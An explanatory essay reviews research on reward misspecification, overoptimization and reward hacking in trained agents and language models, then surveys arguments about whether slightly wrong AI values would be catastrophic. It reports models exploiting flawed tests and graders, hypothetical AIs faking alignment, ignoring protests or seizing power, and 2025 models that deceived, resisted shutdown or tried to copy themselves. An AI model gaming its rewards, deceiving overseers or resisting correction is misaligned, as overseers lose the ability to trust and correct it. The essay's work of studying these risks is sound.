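Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulated environments. The agents had to steer a few cars among simulated human drivers, set social distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, give insulin to a diabetic patient, or fly a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. For each task, the researchers defined a true reward and one or more flawed proxies, nine proxies in all. They trained on the proxies and scored the agents by the true reward.

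The experiments varied power mainly through the size of the agent's neural network, changing its parameter count by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In single environments, they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. Longer training makes the search more thorough, while finer actions enlarge the reachable set. A larger network may do both, because it can represent policies that a smaller one can't.

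Larger networks often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Finer control over acceleration left a traffic agent's proxy reward about the same but lowered its true reward. More COVID testing, which gave another agent more information about the outbreak, also slightly lowered that agent's true reward.

For four of the nine proxies, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size, a drop that Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In their main example, cars have to merge from a ramp onto a highway. The true reward depends on average commuting time, but the proxy uses average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car into the traffic, which slows the other drivers a little, while larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp and leave it there.

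Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 drive at 28 meters per second. If it stays put, the other 20 drive at 30, and the average speed is 28.6 even with the stopped car included. Stopping therefore scores higher on the proxy, average speed. But if the highway is 2.8 kilometers long and the stopped car loses ten minutes, the average journey takes 122 seconds, compared with 100 if the car merges.

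This resembles the linear planner's jump from one corner to another, except that the planner jumped because its weights changed. Here the proxy stays the same, and the agent becomes able to find a policy that scores higher on it. Tests on small networks would not have revealed the problem. Pan and colleagues also tried three simple detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. Each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

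### Wrong weights and wrong concepts

Pan and colleagues sorted their proxies by type of error. Some have only weight errors, which they call misweighting. Others use the wrong concept, such as speed in place of commuting time, or measure the right thing over too narrow a scope. The last column shows whether the proxy led to low true reward:

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Type of error | Low true reward? |
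|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalizes acceleration too little | weight | no |
| Traffic | penalizes lane changes too little | weight | yes, suddenly |
| COVID | penalizes harm to health too little | weight | no |
| Riverraid | gives smooth movement too little weight | weight | no |
| Traffic | counts speed instead of commuting time | concept | yes, suddenly |
| COVID | ignores political cost | concept | yes, suddenly |
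| Riverraid | adds a penalty for shooting | concept | no |
| Insulin | counts medical risk instead of cost | concept | yes |
| Traffic | measures speed only near the merge | scope | yes, suddenly |

One of the four misweighted proxies led to low true reward, compared with four of the five others. This fits the view that wrong weights are the milder kind of error, but the sample is tiny. If the type of error made no difference and five of the nine proxies failed, there would still be a one in six chance that at most one of the failures was a misweighted proxy.

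The count may also understate how often misweighted proxies fail. In a separate Riverraid run, the proxy penalized jerky movement too lightly, and Pan and colleagues varied the length of training instead of the network's size. The true reward rose with the proxy reward at first, then fell as training continued. This is direct evidence that more search can do harm when a weight is wrong, though it comes from one proxy in one game. If this run counts as a failure, the split becomes two of four against four of five, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about four times in ten.

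In the data set Pan and colleagues built to test their detectors, one of the researchers labeled 7 of 10 agents as problematic in one misweighted traffic task and 9 of 12 in another, although the table lists only one misweighted traffic proxy as harmful. The labels compare each agent's true reward with that of other agents, so they don't show that the true reward fell as networks grew.

Some of the results count as failures only under certain definitions of the true goal. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues call this a failure because they judge it for a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, but a patient who cared mainly about health would call it an improvement.

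These experiments can't show how the loss depends on the size of a weight error, because each of the nine proxies was fixed. They also don't measure regret, which can grow even while the true reward rises.

### Overoptimization curves

Research on this question in language models goes back largely to Gao and colleagues. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers to train and test smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which served as proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the 6-billion-parameter model.

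Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized model and the original. The true score, measured from the original model's average, followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. With best-of-n sampling, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and it is back where it started at d = α/β. Halving β therefore doubles both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

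Gao and colleagues had expected a larger language model to exploit the proxy faster, but it didn't. A model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher true score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. Their true scores peaked at nearly the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and true score was almost the same for both. Gao and colleagues stress that they tested only two sizes, and that neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy on purpose.

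The error in these experiments is whatever the proxy failed to learn, which is more than a wrong weight. Gao and colleagues attribute the falls mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length and keep doing so even when answers are far too long. The weight on length is about right for ordinary answers but wrong for extreme ones, as with the town's spending on clinics.

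*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, and found that their results fit the same curve as reinforcement learning. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length, so weaker models may not always be safer to train on a flawed measure.

### Whether larger models exploit flaws more

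Three studies each trained language models of several sizes on a single flawed reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used questions about images. The model was supposed to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones, but the reward checked only the form of the response and strongly favored refusal. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) rewarded models for writing programs that passed an incomplete set of tests with known loopholes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) rewarded medical answers for meeting items on a checklist, but the language model that graded them was too generous.

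| Study | Flaw in the reward | Model sizes (billions of parameters) | Result, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | missing feature | 2, 4, 8, 32 | 42.6%, 33.2%, 19.1% and 18.3% of answers exploit the flaw |
| Beigi and colleagues | exploitable tests | 1.5, 7, 14 | 8%, 48% and 65% of answers exploit the flaw |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | generous grader | 7, 14, 32 | the share of new credit that is undeserved rises by about 25 points at every size |

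Exploitation fell with model size in one study, rose in another and grew at the same rate across sizes in the third, probably because exploiting the flaws takes different amounts of skill. Any model can learn to refuse, and a larger one is more likely to answer well without being rewarded for it. Fooling a set of software tests requires some understanding of how the tests work. When Beigi and colleagues showed the trained models programs that cheat, the smallest model fully explained the cheating in 10 percent of cases and the two larger ones in 62 and 78 percent.

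Training can still do harm when the rate of exploitation is lower. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, 54.9 percent of the largest model's answers were worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning. That share fell to 26.4 percent when the reward also compared answers with a reference answer. The effect of model size also depended on the training method. Under a reward designed to be extremely easy to exploit, the rate of exploitation fell from 67.2 percent in the 2-billion model to 45.5 percent in the 8-billion model with one method, but stayed at 67 to 68 percent with another.

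Stronger models also did better in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 30 programming tasks that involves no further training. Coding agents can see tests that check a program's features separately, while hidden tests check whether the features work together. Nearly all the agents passed almost all of the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden results, although none closed it. The visible tests are the proxy here, and they give no incentive to make the features work together, but a model that can build a sound program passes the hidden tests anyway.

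But among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden results grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Still, the result suggests that the gap can widen even as models improve, if people use the better models for much larger projects.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed language models in small simulated worlds with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Reinforcement learning raised the reward but not the safety score, which sometimes fell, and larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, did no better. The visible reward omits safety altogether, so this experiment also tests the effect of a missing feature.

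### Longer training

Longer training widened the gap between proxy and true reward more consistently. In Beigi and colleagues' main experiment, the share of incomplete tests passed rose to 0.86, while the score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Switching to the complete tests late in training nearly stopped the cheating, but when the incomplete tests returned, cheating became common again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

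Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same model with two graders of different quality. Judged against a panel of three stronger models, the weak grader wrongly approved 10.3 percent of medical checklist items and the strong grader 4.8 percent. During training with the weak grader, the share of newly earned credit that all three panel models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent, with no upward trend.

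A separate medical benchmark showed the same contrast. Under the weak grader, the model's score peaked at step 200 and later lost a quarter of its gain, while under the strong grader it kept nearly all of its gain to the end. So over this length of training, a grader with about half the error rate prevented the decline rather than halving it. But these are errors in measuring features, not in weighting them. Longer training might also still have caused a decline under the strong grader.

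The better grader also couldn't fix flaws in the checklist itself. About 90 percent of the checklist's weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9 percent rewarded it for avoiding errors or other faults. Judges using the checklist preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts, but judges of the same kind who rated the answers without it preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much more long-winded.

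This is partly a weight error, since the checklist gives some weight to accuracy but probably too little, and partly an omission, since no list can cover every way an answer might mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights in the next experiment, which would help separate the effects of the two problems.

The effect of longer training can also depend on model size. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories that a 4-billion-parameter judge preferred, and used a 32-billion-parameter judge as the reference. When the smaller judge reasoned before its verdict, the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, reached the highest peak reference score but began to decline around step 130. A 4-billion-parameter model peaked around step 320, and two smaller models peaked near the end of the 460 steps. When the judge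 gave its verdict directly, larger models did better.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues' finding about larger models. They compared models at the same divergence from their starting points, whereas Raychev and colleagues compared them by training step. The reference judge may also be a poor measure of quality. In one run with high ratings, 94 percent of the stories opened with the same line.

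### More samples per question

Best-of-n sampling tests search more directly, because the model stays the same. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) applied it to proxy reward models trained on different amounts of data. As the number of samples grew, the true reward sometimes rose and then fell, as in Gao and colleagues' curves, but with some proxies it fell from the start. With others it stayed flat or fell over a wide range and then rose at high sample counts. The falls were larger when the proxy was trained on less data or on noisy labels.

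Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of data can support. They repeated Gao and colleagues' setup with a reference model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the divergence from the original model. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization has nothing left to gain and may do harm. This formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their experiments.

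For best-of-n sampling, K is approximately log n − 1, so the number of samples worth drawing grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons in the data. Increasing the comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about a quarter, ignoring constants.

This gives a rough estimate of what it takes to improve the proxy as the agent's power grows. It applies to proxies that have to learn the value of each answer from comparisons. Like Marklund and colleagues' theorem, Aouad and colleagues' theory assumes that the values of different answers are independent, so it doesn't describe a proxy that already has the right features and needs only better weights.

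### What a direct test would have to vary

Two recent reports address weights more directly. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to produce process models, which are formal descriptions of workflows, and varied the weights on different aspects of quality. Extra weight on one aspect often failed to improve it. The larger model's output tended to be easier to understand but have more formal errors, regardless of which aspect got extra weight. Behavior thus depends less closely on the weights than in the planner's case, at least when training stops short of the proxy's best outcome. However, the two models come from different families, so comparing them can't show the effect of greater optimization power.

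*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's report, describes a reward that adds points for a correct answer to points for good habits, such as avoiding redundant steps. The points for good habits are often easier to earn, so the model collects those and its answers are correct less often. The reward includes every intended feature, but part of the problem is that it adds them together, since good habits are worth little when the answer is wrong. The report doesn't compare models of different power.

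Karwowski and colleagues' simulations varied the size of the error and the thoroughness of the search together, but in small environments with randomly drawn rewards. A direct test on trained neural networks would need a true reward that is a known weighted sum of features, and a proxy that measures every feature correctly. Pan and colleagues' traffic simulator would be suitable, with commuting time and acceleration as the features. The experimenter could train some agents with the right weight on acceleration and others with weights 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent too low, then repeat this at several levels of optimization power.

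Estimating regret requires comparing against agents trained with the right weight. Most of the studies above can't estimate it, because they compare the true score only with the proxy score or with an earlier true score.

An experiment would have to vary network size, length of training and the range of available actions separately, because a more thorough search and a larger reachable set can have opposite effects. It would also have to vary the shape of the trade-off, which determined whether the planner's relative regret stayed level or rose as the budget grew.

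Such a test would take a lot of computing with language models because the effects of small weight errors are hard to detect. The council's error reduces the value achieved by about 2 percent from the best possible. Suppose that true reward has a standard deviation of 5 percent across otherwise identical training runs. Showing a 2 percent loss at two standard errors would then take about 50 runs with the right weights and 50 with the wrong ones. Mahmoud and colleagues needed 16 processors for about a day and a half per run, and lacked the resources to repeat any of their runs. At that rate, a comparison at one level of power would take about 2,400 processor-days.

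## Whether the results carry over to the values of AI systems

Because there is no direct test, people who disagree about the values of future AI systems argue from theory, from comparisons with humans and from the behavior of current models. They usually imagine an AI that has nearly the right values and is far more capable than any person, and ask what kind of world it would create.

### Yudkowsky's two arguments

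In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that unless detailed human values shape the future, it "will contain almost nothing of worth". He imagines three minds that have nearly all human values. One lacks boredom and replays a single excellent experience forever. Another enjoys feelings of love and discovery without caring whether it has loved or discovered anything. The last makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose loss alone would ruin the future, but he doesn't claim this of every value.

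Each of these minds gives no weight to something vital, so they are more like King Midas than the council's planner. Carlsmith also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that if someone has an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and begins to mutate it, the value that an AI creates from it "falls off rapidly". This is closer to the subject of small errors, but the size of the error depends on where the mutation lands. In a weight stored as a 16-bit fraction, flipping the first bit changes the weight by a half, and flipping the last changes it by 1/65,536. A mutation in the part that defines happiness might leave nothing recognizable as happiness.

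*Goodhart's Curse*, titled after Yudkowsky's term, gives a reason to expect errors to do more harm as optimization power grows. It builds on the regressional effect, which is that the highest-scoring option tends to be overrated. The effect is most harmful when the bad options are also the hardest to judge. In the essay's example, five actions are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are worth −$20 each, and the estimates have a standard deviation of $100. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate chooses a bad one about nine times in ten and loses $17 on average, compared with $5 if it chose at random.

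A more capable AI considers more options, so it can find smaller flaws. Yudkowsky argues that this can remain a problem even if the AI treats its current values as an uncertain estimate of what people want and improves the estimate as it learns. The designers still have to define what the AI is estimating, and they may define it slightly wrongly. Suppose they define human values by reference to human brains. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it listens when people tell it to stop, and the error does no harm. Later it scans a brain, concludes that by this definition people want heroin above all else, and stops treating their protests as evidence of what they want.

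*Goodhart's Curse* says that nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions under which the curse applies. When the proxy and the true value are correlated normal variables, for example, picking the option with the highest proxy score is still the best strategy. The article also notes that the outcome that is best for people can score fairly well on a proxy even when the outcome that scores highest on it is worthless to them. An AI that maximized smiles might fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces, but one that maximized true happiness would still produce more smiles than usual.

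### Carlsmith's reconstruction

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith reconstructs the case for fragility roughly as follows:

1. Two slightly different utility functions agree fairly well about familiar outcomes.
2. An extreme optimizer searches a much larger space, where the agreement breaks down.
3. The fact that an outcome scores highest on one function is then no evidence about its value on the other, so we should expect it to be as good as a random outcome.
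4. A random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to people.

Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down. Wrong weights alone often don't break it, as in the case of independent, normally distributed features.

An AI's objective generally stops agreeing with what people want only if it rewards something they don't want, omits something they do want, or is wrong about how value changes in extreme cases. If it rewards something worthless, that thing must also keep adding to the AI's score after gains in what people want have slowed. The AI must have enough resources, or search thoroughly enough, to reach that point. It must also keep maximizing the same objective, with nobody able to correct it.

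Carlsmith also notes that the argument applies to differences between humans. People who agree in ordinary life, such as a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty, might want very different worlds if they had unlimited power. Even two utilitarians could settle on slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure. If tiny differences in values are ruinous, each of us should expect a nearly worthless future under anyone else's rule, and perhaps under our own after a book changes our mind.

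Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion and thinks many people would create something far better than a worthless universe. Anyone who agrees has to explain what protects people from small differences in one another's values but wouldn't protect them from small differences in an AI's. One answer is that human values would converge if people reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and so far undefended hypothesis. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, also casts doubt on it. People who think well-being consists of pleasure and people who think it consists of satisfied desires both favor good health today, because health serves both. As their power to redesign lives grew, the two groups would want increasingly different lives.

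### How much error people could tolerate

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same differences between people. If people would still disagree after any amount of reflection, then human values occupy a region rather than a single point. Putting an AI with values inside that region in charge would be no worse, on average, than putting another person in charge. This is a modest standard, and Grace grants that the outcome could still be a huge loss compared with a future guided by one's own values.

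Grace also objects to the word "fragile", because Yudkowsky's examples show that value is lost when one of its components goes to zero, which implies little about smaller changes. A face without a nose no longer looks like a face, but image generators trained on many faces don't leave out noses. Grace finds it hard to describe a slight difference that would be catastrophic, and wonders whether the worry is about an AI that "values satisfaction a smidgen more relative to joy than it should".

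For that kind of error, there is a guarantee that holds at any level of power. Suppose that the true value V is a sum of good things, that none of them can fall below zero, and that every weight in the proxy U is within 10 percent of the right one. Then U always lies between 0.9V and 1.1V. If the agent picks x̂ when the best outcome is x*,

1.1·V(x̂) ≥ U(x̂) ≥ U(x*) ≥ 0.9·V(x*)

so its choice is worth at least 0.9/1.1, or 82 percent, of the best. With errors of up to 1 percent, the figure is 98 percent. The size of the budget, the quality of the search and the growth rates of the features make no difference.

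The guarantee doesn't cover worthless lamps, because no positive weight is within 10 percent of zero. It also fails if there are bad things as well as good ones. Suppose that settling a planet creates 10 units of happiness and 11 of suffering, so each settlement makes the universe worse by one unit. An AI that overrates happiness by 10 percent and underrates suffering by 10 percent counts 11 units of happiness against 9.9 of suffering, so it settles every planet it can reach. This AI has the right features with the right signs and nearly the right weights, yet the damage grows in proportion to the number of planets it can reach. The example assumes that the happiness and the suffering come together. If the AI could easily create the happiness alone, it would.

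The comparison with faces also has a weakness, because an image generator produces typical faces and doesn't search for the image that some face detector scores highest. Carlsmith notes that image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples (images altered to fool them) in ways that people aren't, but concludes that such classifiers can still be reliable enough for real use. Grace names a further exception, that an AI might understand it is in training and pretend to have the intended values. Its real values could then be almost anything.

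### Caring imperfectly about a brother

One possible counterexample to the fragility argument is a person who wants their brother to have a good life by his own standards but misjudges some of what he wants. If power made every imperfect aim ruinous, this person would ruin their brother's life if given centuries to grow wiser and more capable. Few people who imagine themselves in that position expect that they would. Either their care is somehow perfect, they are wrong about themselves, or the argument is wrong about some imperfect aims.

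Defenders of the argument can reply that evolution spent a very long time building concern for relatives into human brains, and that nobody has done the same for AI. This explains where the concern came from but doesn't explain why it would survive greater power. A better reply is that people don't search very hard for the best plan. Someone who rated a trillion plans for their brother by gut feeling and carried out the top-rated one might well do something terrible. But a sensible person would foresee the problem and not choose that way.

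The example therefore makes it plausible that an agent can be very capable and still allow for flaws in its own judgment. It is weaker evidence about agents with extreme power, because nobody has watched a person acquire that much, and people may predict their own behavior badly. The example also depends on the brother's protests continuing to matter. In Yudkowsky's story about heroin, the AI's concern for people fails because their protests stop mattering to it.

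### An agent with mixed aims

Another challenge concerns an agent that wants several things, only some of which people value. It might devote half the reachable universe to happiness, the other half to something people find pointless, and a few planets to ordinary human life. To someone who cares only about happiness, this future is half as good as it could be, however powerful the agent is.

Whether an agent would divide its resources like this depends on how it combines its aims. The table shows the share that goes to what people value if the agent maximizes a weighted sum of two aims whose worth grows in the same way:

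| Weight on what people value | Logarithmic | Square root | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 31% | none |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.2% | none |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.01% | none |

A linear agent puts all its resources into its main aim, so having mixed aims protects only if returns diminish or the agent follows a rule that guarantees each aim a share.

A small share of the galaxies may still be plenty, depending on what people value. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) puts the number within humanity's reach at 20 billion, so even 0.01 percent is about two million. People who want ordinary human lives would have far more than they need, but people who value every additional galaxy equally would lose nearly everything.

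The result improves greatly if the AI's strange aim levels off but the value it places on what people want does not. Carlsmith asks whether developers could make an AI's values saturate, if saturation is what would keep differences between people from becoming ruinous. The lamp calculation can be repeated with the roles reversed. Suppose that x units spent on the strange aim are worth 1 − e^(−x) to the AI, and each unit spent on what people value is worth 0.01. The AI then spends about five units on its own aim and the rest on what people value.

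Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the premise that people's interests would get any weight. *Resources for Chapter 5*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly, and that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. An AI that enjoyed friendly conversation, for example, might build better conversation partners than humans. Another supplement, *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, treats scenarios in which people survive as unlikely and, in most cases, still catastrophic. On this view, even a weight of 0.01 would help people only if it were on the right thing, and training gives no reason to expect that.

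If several agents share power, they may do better by trading than by simply dividing resources. Forethought imagines one group that wants a pleasant human civilization in the Milky Way and another that wants to maximize happiness anywhere. If the second group takes all the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. Agents gain less from trade when their values are almost alike. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but serve different gods, each has more to gain from a deal with Claudia, who cares about the environment, than from a deal with the other. Trade also creates opportunities for extortion, since an agent can threaten to produce whatever its rival hates most. MacAskill once thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 percent of what it could be. After weighing arguments about moral convergence and trade, he raised the figure to between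 5 and 10 percent.

### Whether AI systems maximize one fixed function

Grace points out that nothing in the physical world maximizes a utility function exactly, because the calculation is intractable. Real systems approximate this to varying degrees, from thermostats to people and beyond. A robot that worked from a huge number of reflexes could keep a house tidy without looking for strange new ways to tidy it. If slight errors in their values make maximizers dangerous, those errors also make maximizers disappointing products, so buyers have some reason to prefer systems that maximize less strongly.

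However, an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources, so it has a reason to fix them. Grace accepts that this pressure exists but doubts that it reliably leads to a sensible utility function. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it decides to value oranges the same as pears, its preferences are still circular.

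In a 2025 essay on human-like motivations, Carlsmith grants that long-term goals are fragile under extreme optimization but denies that safety requires getting them right. He wants developers to build an AI that follows instructions safely, not one they would trust to run the universe. It then matters most that the AI refuses to seize power or to resist shutdown in the situations it actually meets.

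This leaves more room for error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI's aversion to seizing power counts for 100 and that seizing power would gain it 20 on its other aims. Errors of 10 or 20 percent in either number don't change its decision, just as small errors don't move a linear planner to a different corner. But if the gain grows with the AI's power while the aversion stays at 100, the AI will choose to seize power once the gain exceeds 100.

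An absolute rule against seizing power would avoid this problem. However, as Carlsmith acknowledges, an AI with long-term goals may look for the nearest plan that the rule doesn't forbid. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI would keep refusing to seize power, but still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such refusals in smarter-than-human AIs with alien motivations. By Carlsmith's account, Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to aim for an AI that accepts correction, but expect developers to fail.

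As evidence, Carlsmith reviews misbehavior in the models of 2025, some of which had deceived people, resisted shutdown or tried to copy themselves. They mostly did so for recognizable reasons, such as being helpful or finishing a task, or while switching between personas. In some cases they may have sought power or survival for its own sake. Carlsmith hadn't yet seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue for a strange long-term goal, but warns that this could change fast. Those models, at least, didn't look like maximizers of a single fixed, alien function. Carlsmith also objects that pessimists count strange behavior as evidence that alignment is hard but don't count good behavior in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easier.

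Training can go wrong by fitting an AI to its objective too loosely or too closely. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that trained systems always depart from the objective their developers specify, however good it is, because models, data and training methods are all limited. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* raises the concern that training will fit a hypothetical brain-like AI's motivations to the reward too closely. Such an AI would exploit the reward's mistakes, for example by kidnapping people to make them give positive feedback.

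*Take Goodhart Seriously* adds that without a mathematical description of such gaps, nobody can tell a harmless one from a ruinous one. The 82 percent guarantee describes one harmless kind, but developers could rely on it only if they knew their AI's errors were of that kind.

### Wrong weights or wrong concepts

Carlsmith gives some reasons to expect AI systems to have roughly the right concepts. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they understand words such as "honesty" and "helpfulness" early in their development. Evolution, by contrast, couldn't aim human motives directly at genetic fitness, because humans had no such concept until recently. Researchers also often find representations inside models that people recognize, although those are the easiest to notice. But a model can understand honesty without being motivated by it. *What Values May an AI Learn?* also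 cautions that AIs may share many human concepts but not all, and suggests that the concept of love may come less naturally to them.

A wrong weight can be hard to distinguish from a wrong concept. Alice and Bob might agree that only pleasure matters but disagree about which experience is the most pleasant. Their theories sound equally close whether Alice values Bob's favorite experience 99 percent as much as her own or not at all. But in the first case, a universe full of Bob's favorite is 99 percent as good to her as one full of her own, and in the second it has no value to her.

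It is hard to say what counts as a small error in an AI's values. Two goals that seem almost identical to a person might be far apart in the way an AI represents the world, and nobody knows which measure of distance is right.

Even with an agreed measure, the question "is human value fragile?" has no single answer. Fragility is how much the final outcome changes when something at the start changes, so it depends on what changes and what happens afterwards. A mistake in the training data can affect the outcome differently from a mistake in a finished utility function. A maximizer and a quantilizer would act very differently on the same flawed utility function, and a society that can retrain or switch off its AI systems is less exposed to such mistakes than one that can't.

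People who agree about human values can therefore still disagree about whether value is fragile, because they expect AI to develop differently. Someone who expects a single maximizer to take control quickly will say that value is fragile, while someone who expects many partly aligned systems that people keep correcting will say that it isn't.

### How human value grows with resources

Much also depends on what people would want from a vast amount of resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, and call a future "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5. A score of 0.5 means that the future is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. They then ask what different moral views require of a mostly great future:

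| How value grows | What a mostly great future requires |
|---|---|
| In proportion to resources, without a ceiling | most reachable resources, in nearly their best use |
| With a ceiling on the value of the whole universe | much the same, because humanity's part is too small to get near the ceiling |
| With a low ceiling on what humanity adds, counting good and bad separately | almost nothing bad anywhere |
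| With a low ceiling on what humanity adds, subtracting bad from good first | a moderate surplus of good |

On the linear view, an ideal civilization that fills only the Milky Way scores one 20-billionth. If good and bad count separately, a civilization spanning 10²² stars can score below 0.5 because one part in 10²² of it is bad. The council's planner had a similar problem when health had a ceiling but the slight harm from lamps had no limit.

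Only the view in the last row is easy to satisfy, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. It implies that a tiny shift in the balance of good and bad could turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one.

These low scores are a form of relative regret. A hundred billion happy people in a peaceful solar system would score almost zero on the linear view, though their world would be far better than today's. The scores are also for futures in which people try no harder than they do now to bring about what is best. The scores therefore support Carlsmith's premise that a random outcome is worth little, but not the premise that slightly wrong values lead to a random outcome.

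The same applies to Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument that the best uses of resources are far better than almost all others. Careless choices would then lose a lot of value, but an agent that misjudges the value of each use by at most 10 percent still gets at least about 82 percent of the best value, however exceptional the best use is.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that the value of the future may be a product of factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that one very low factor makes the total value low. If there are five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth 1/32 as much as the best possible one. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have only 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. In the simple model, 67 factors are enough to bring the average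 that low.

Random scores are again different from slightly wrong weights, but here weight errors do add up. Let an AI divide a budget among N factors whose amounts multiply together, and let it give half of them 20 percent too much weight (as exponents in the product) and half 20 percent too little. The result is worth (1.2 × 0.8)^(N/2) of the best:

| Number of factors | Loss with errors of 20% | Loss with errors of 1% |
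|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 87% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | almost everything | 5% |

If human value has hundreds of factors that multiply together, errors as large as the council's would be ruinous, while errors of 1 percent would remain tolerable. The budget doesn't appear in the formula, so the loss comes from the complexity of human value and not from the AI's power. More power would help if each factor had a ceiling, because an AI with abundant resources could bring every factor close to its ceiling. But an AI that added the factors instead of multiplying them could put all its resources into one factor and leave the others at zero, which would make the total value zero.
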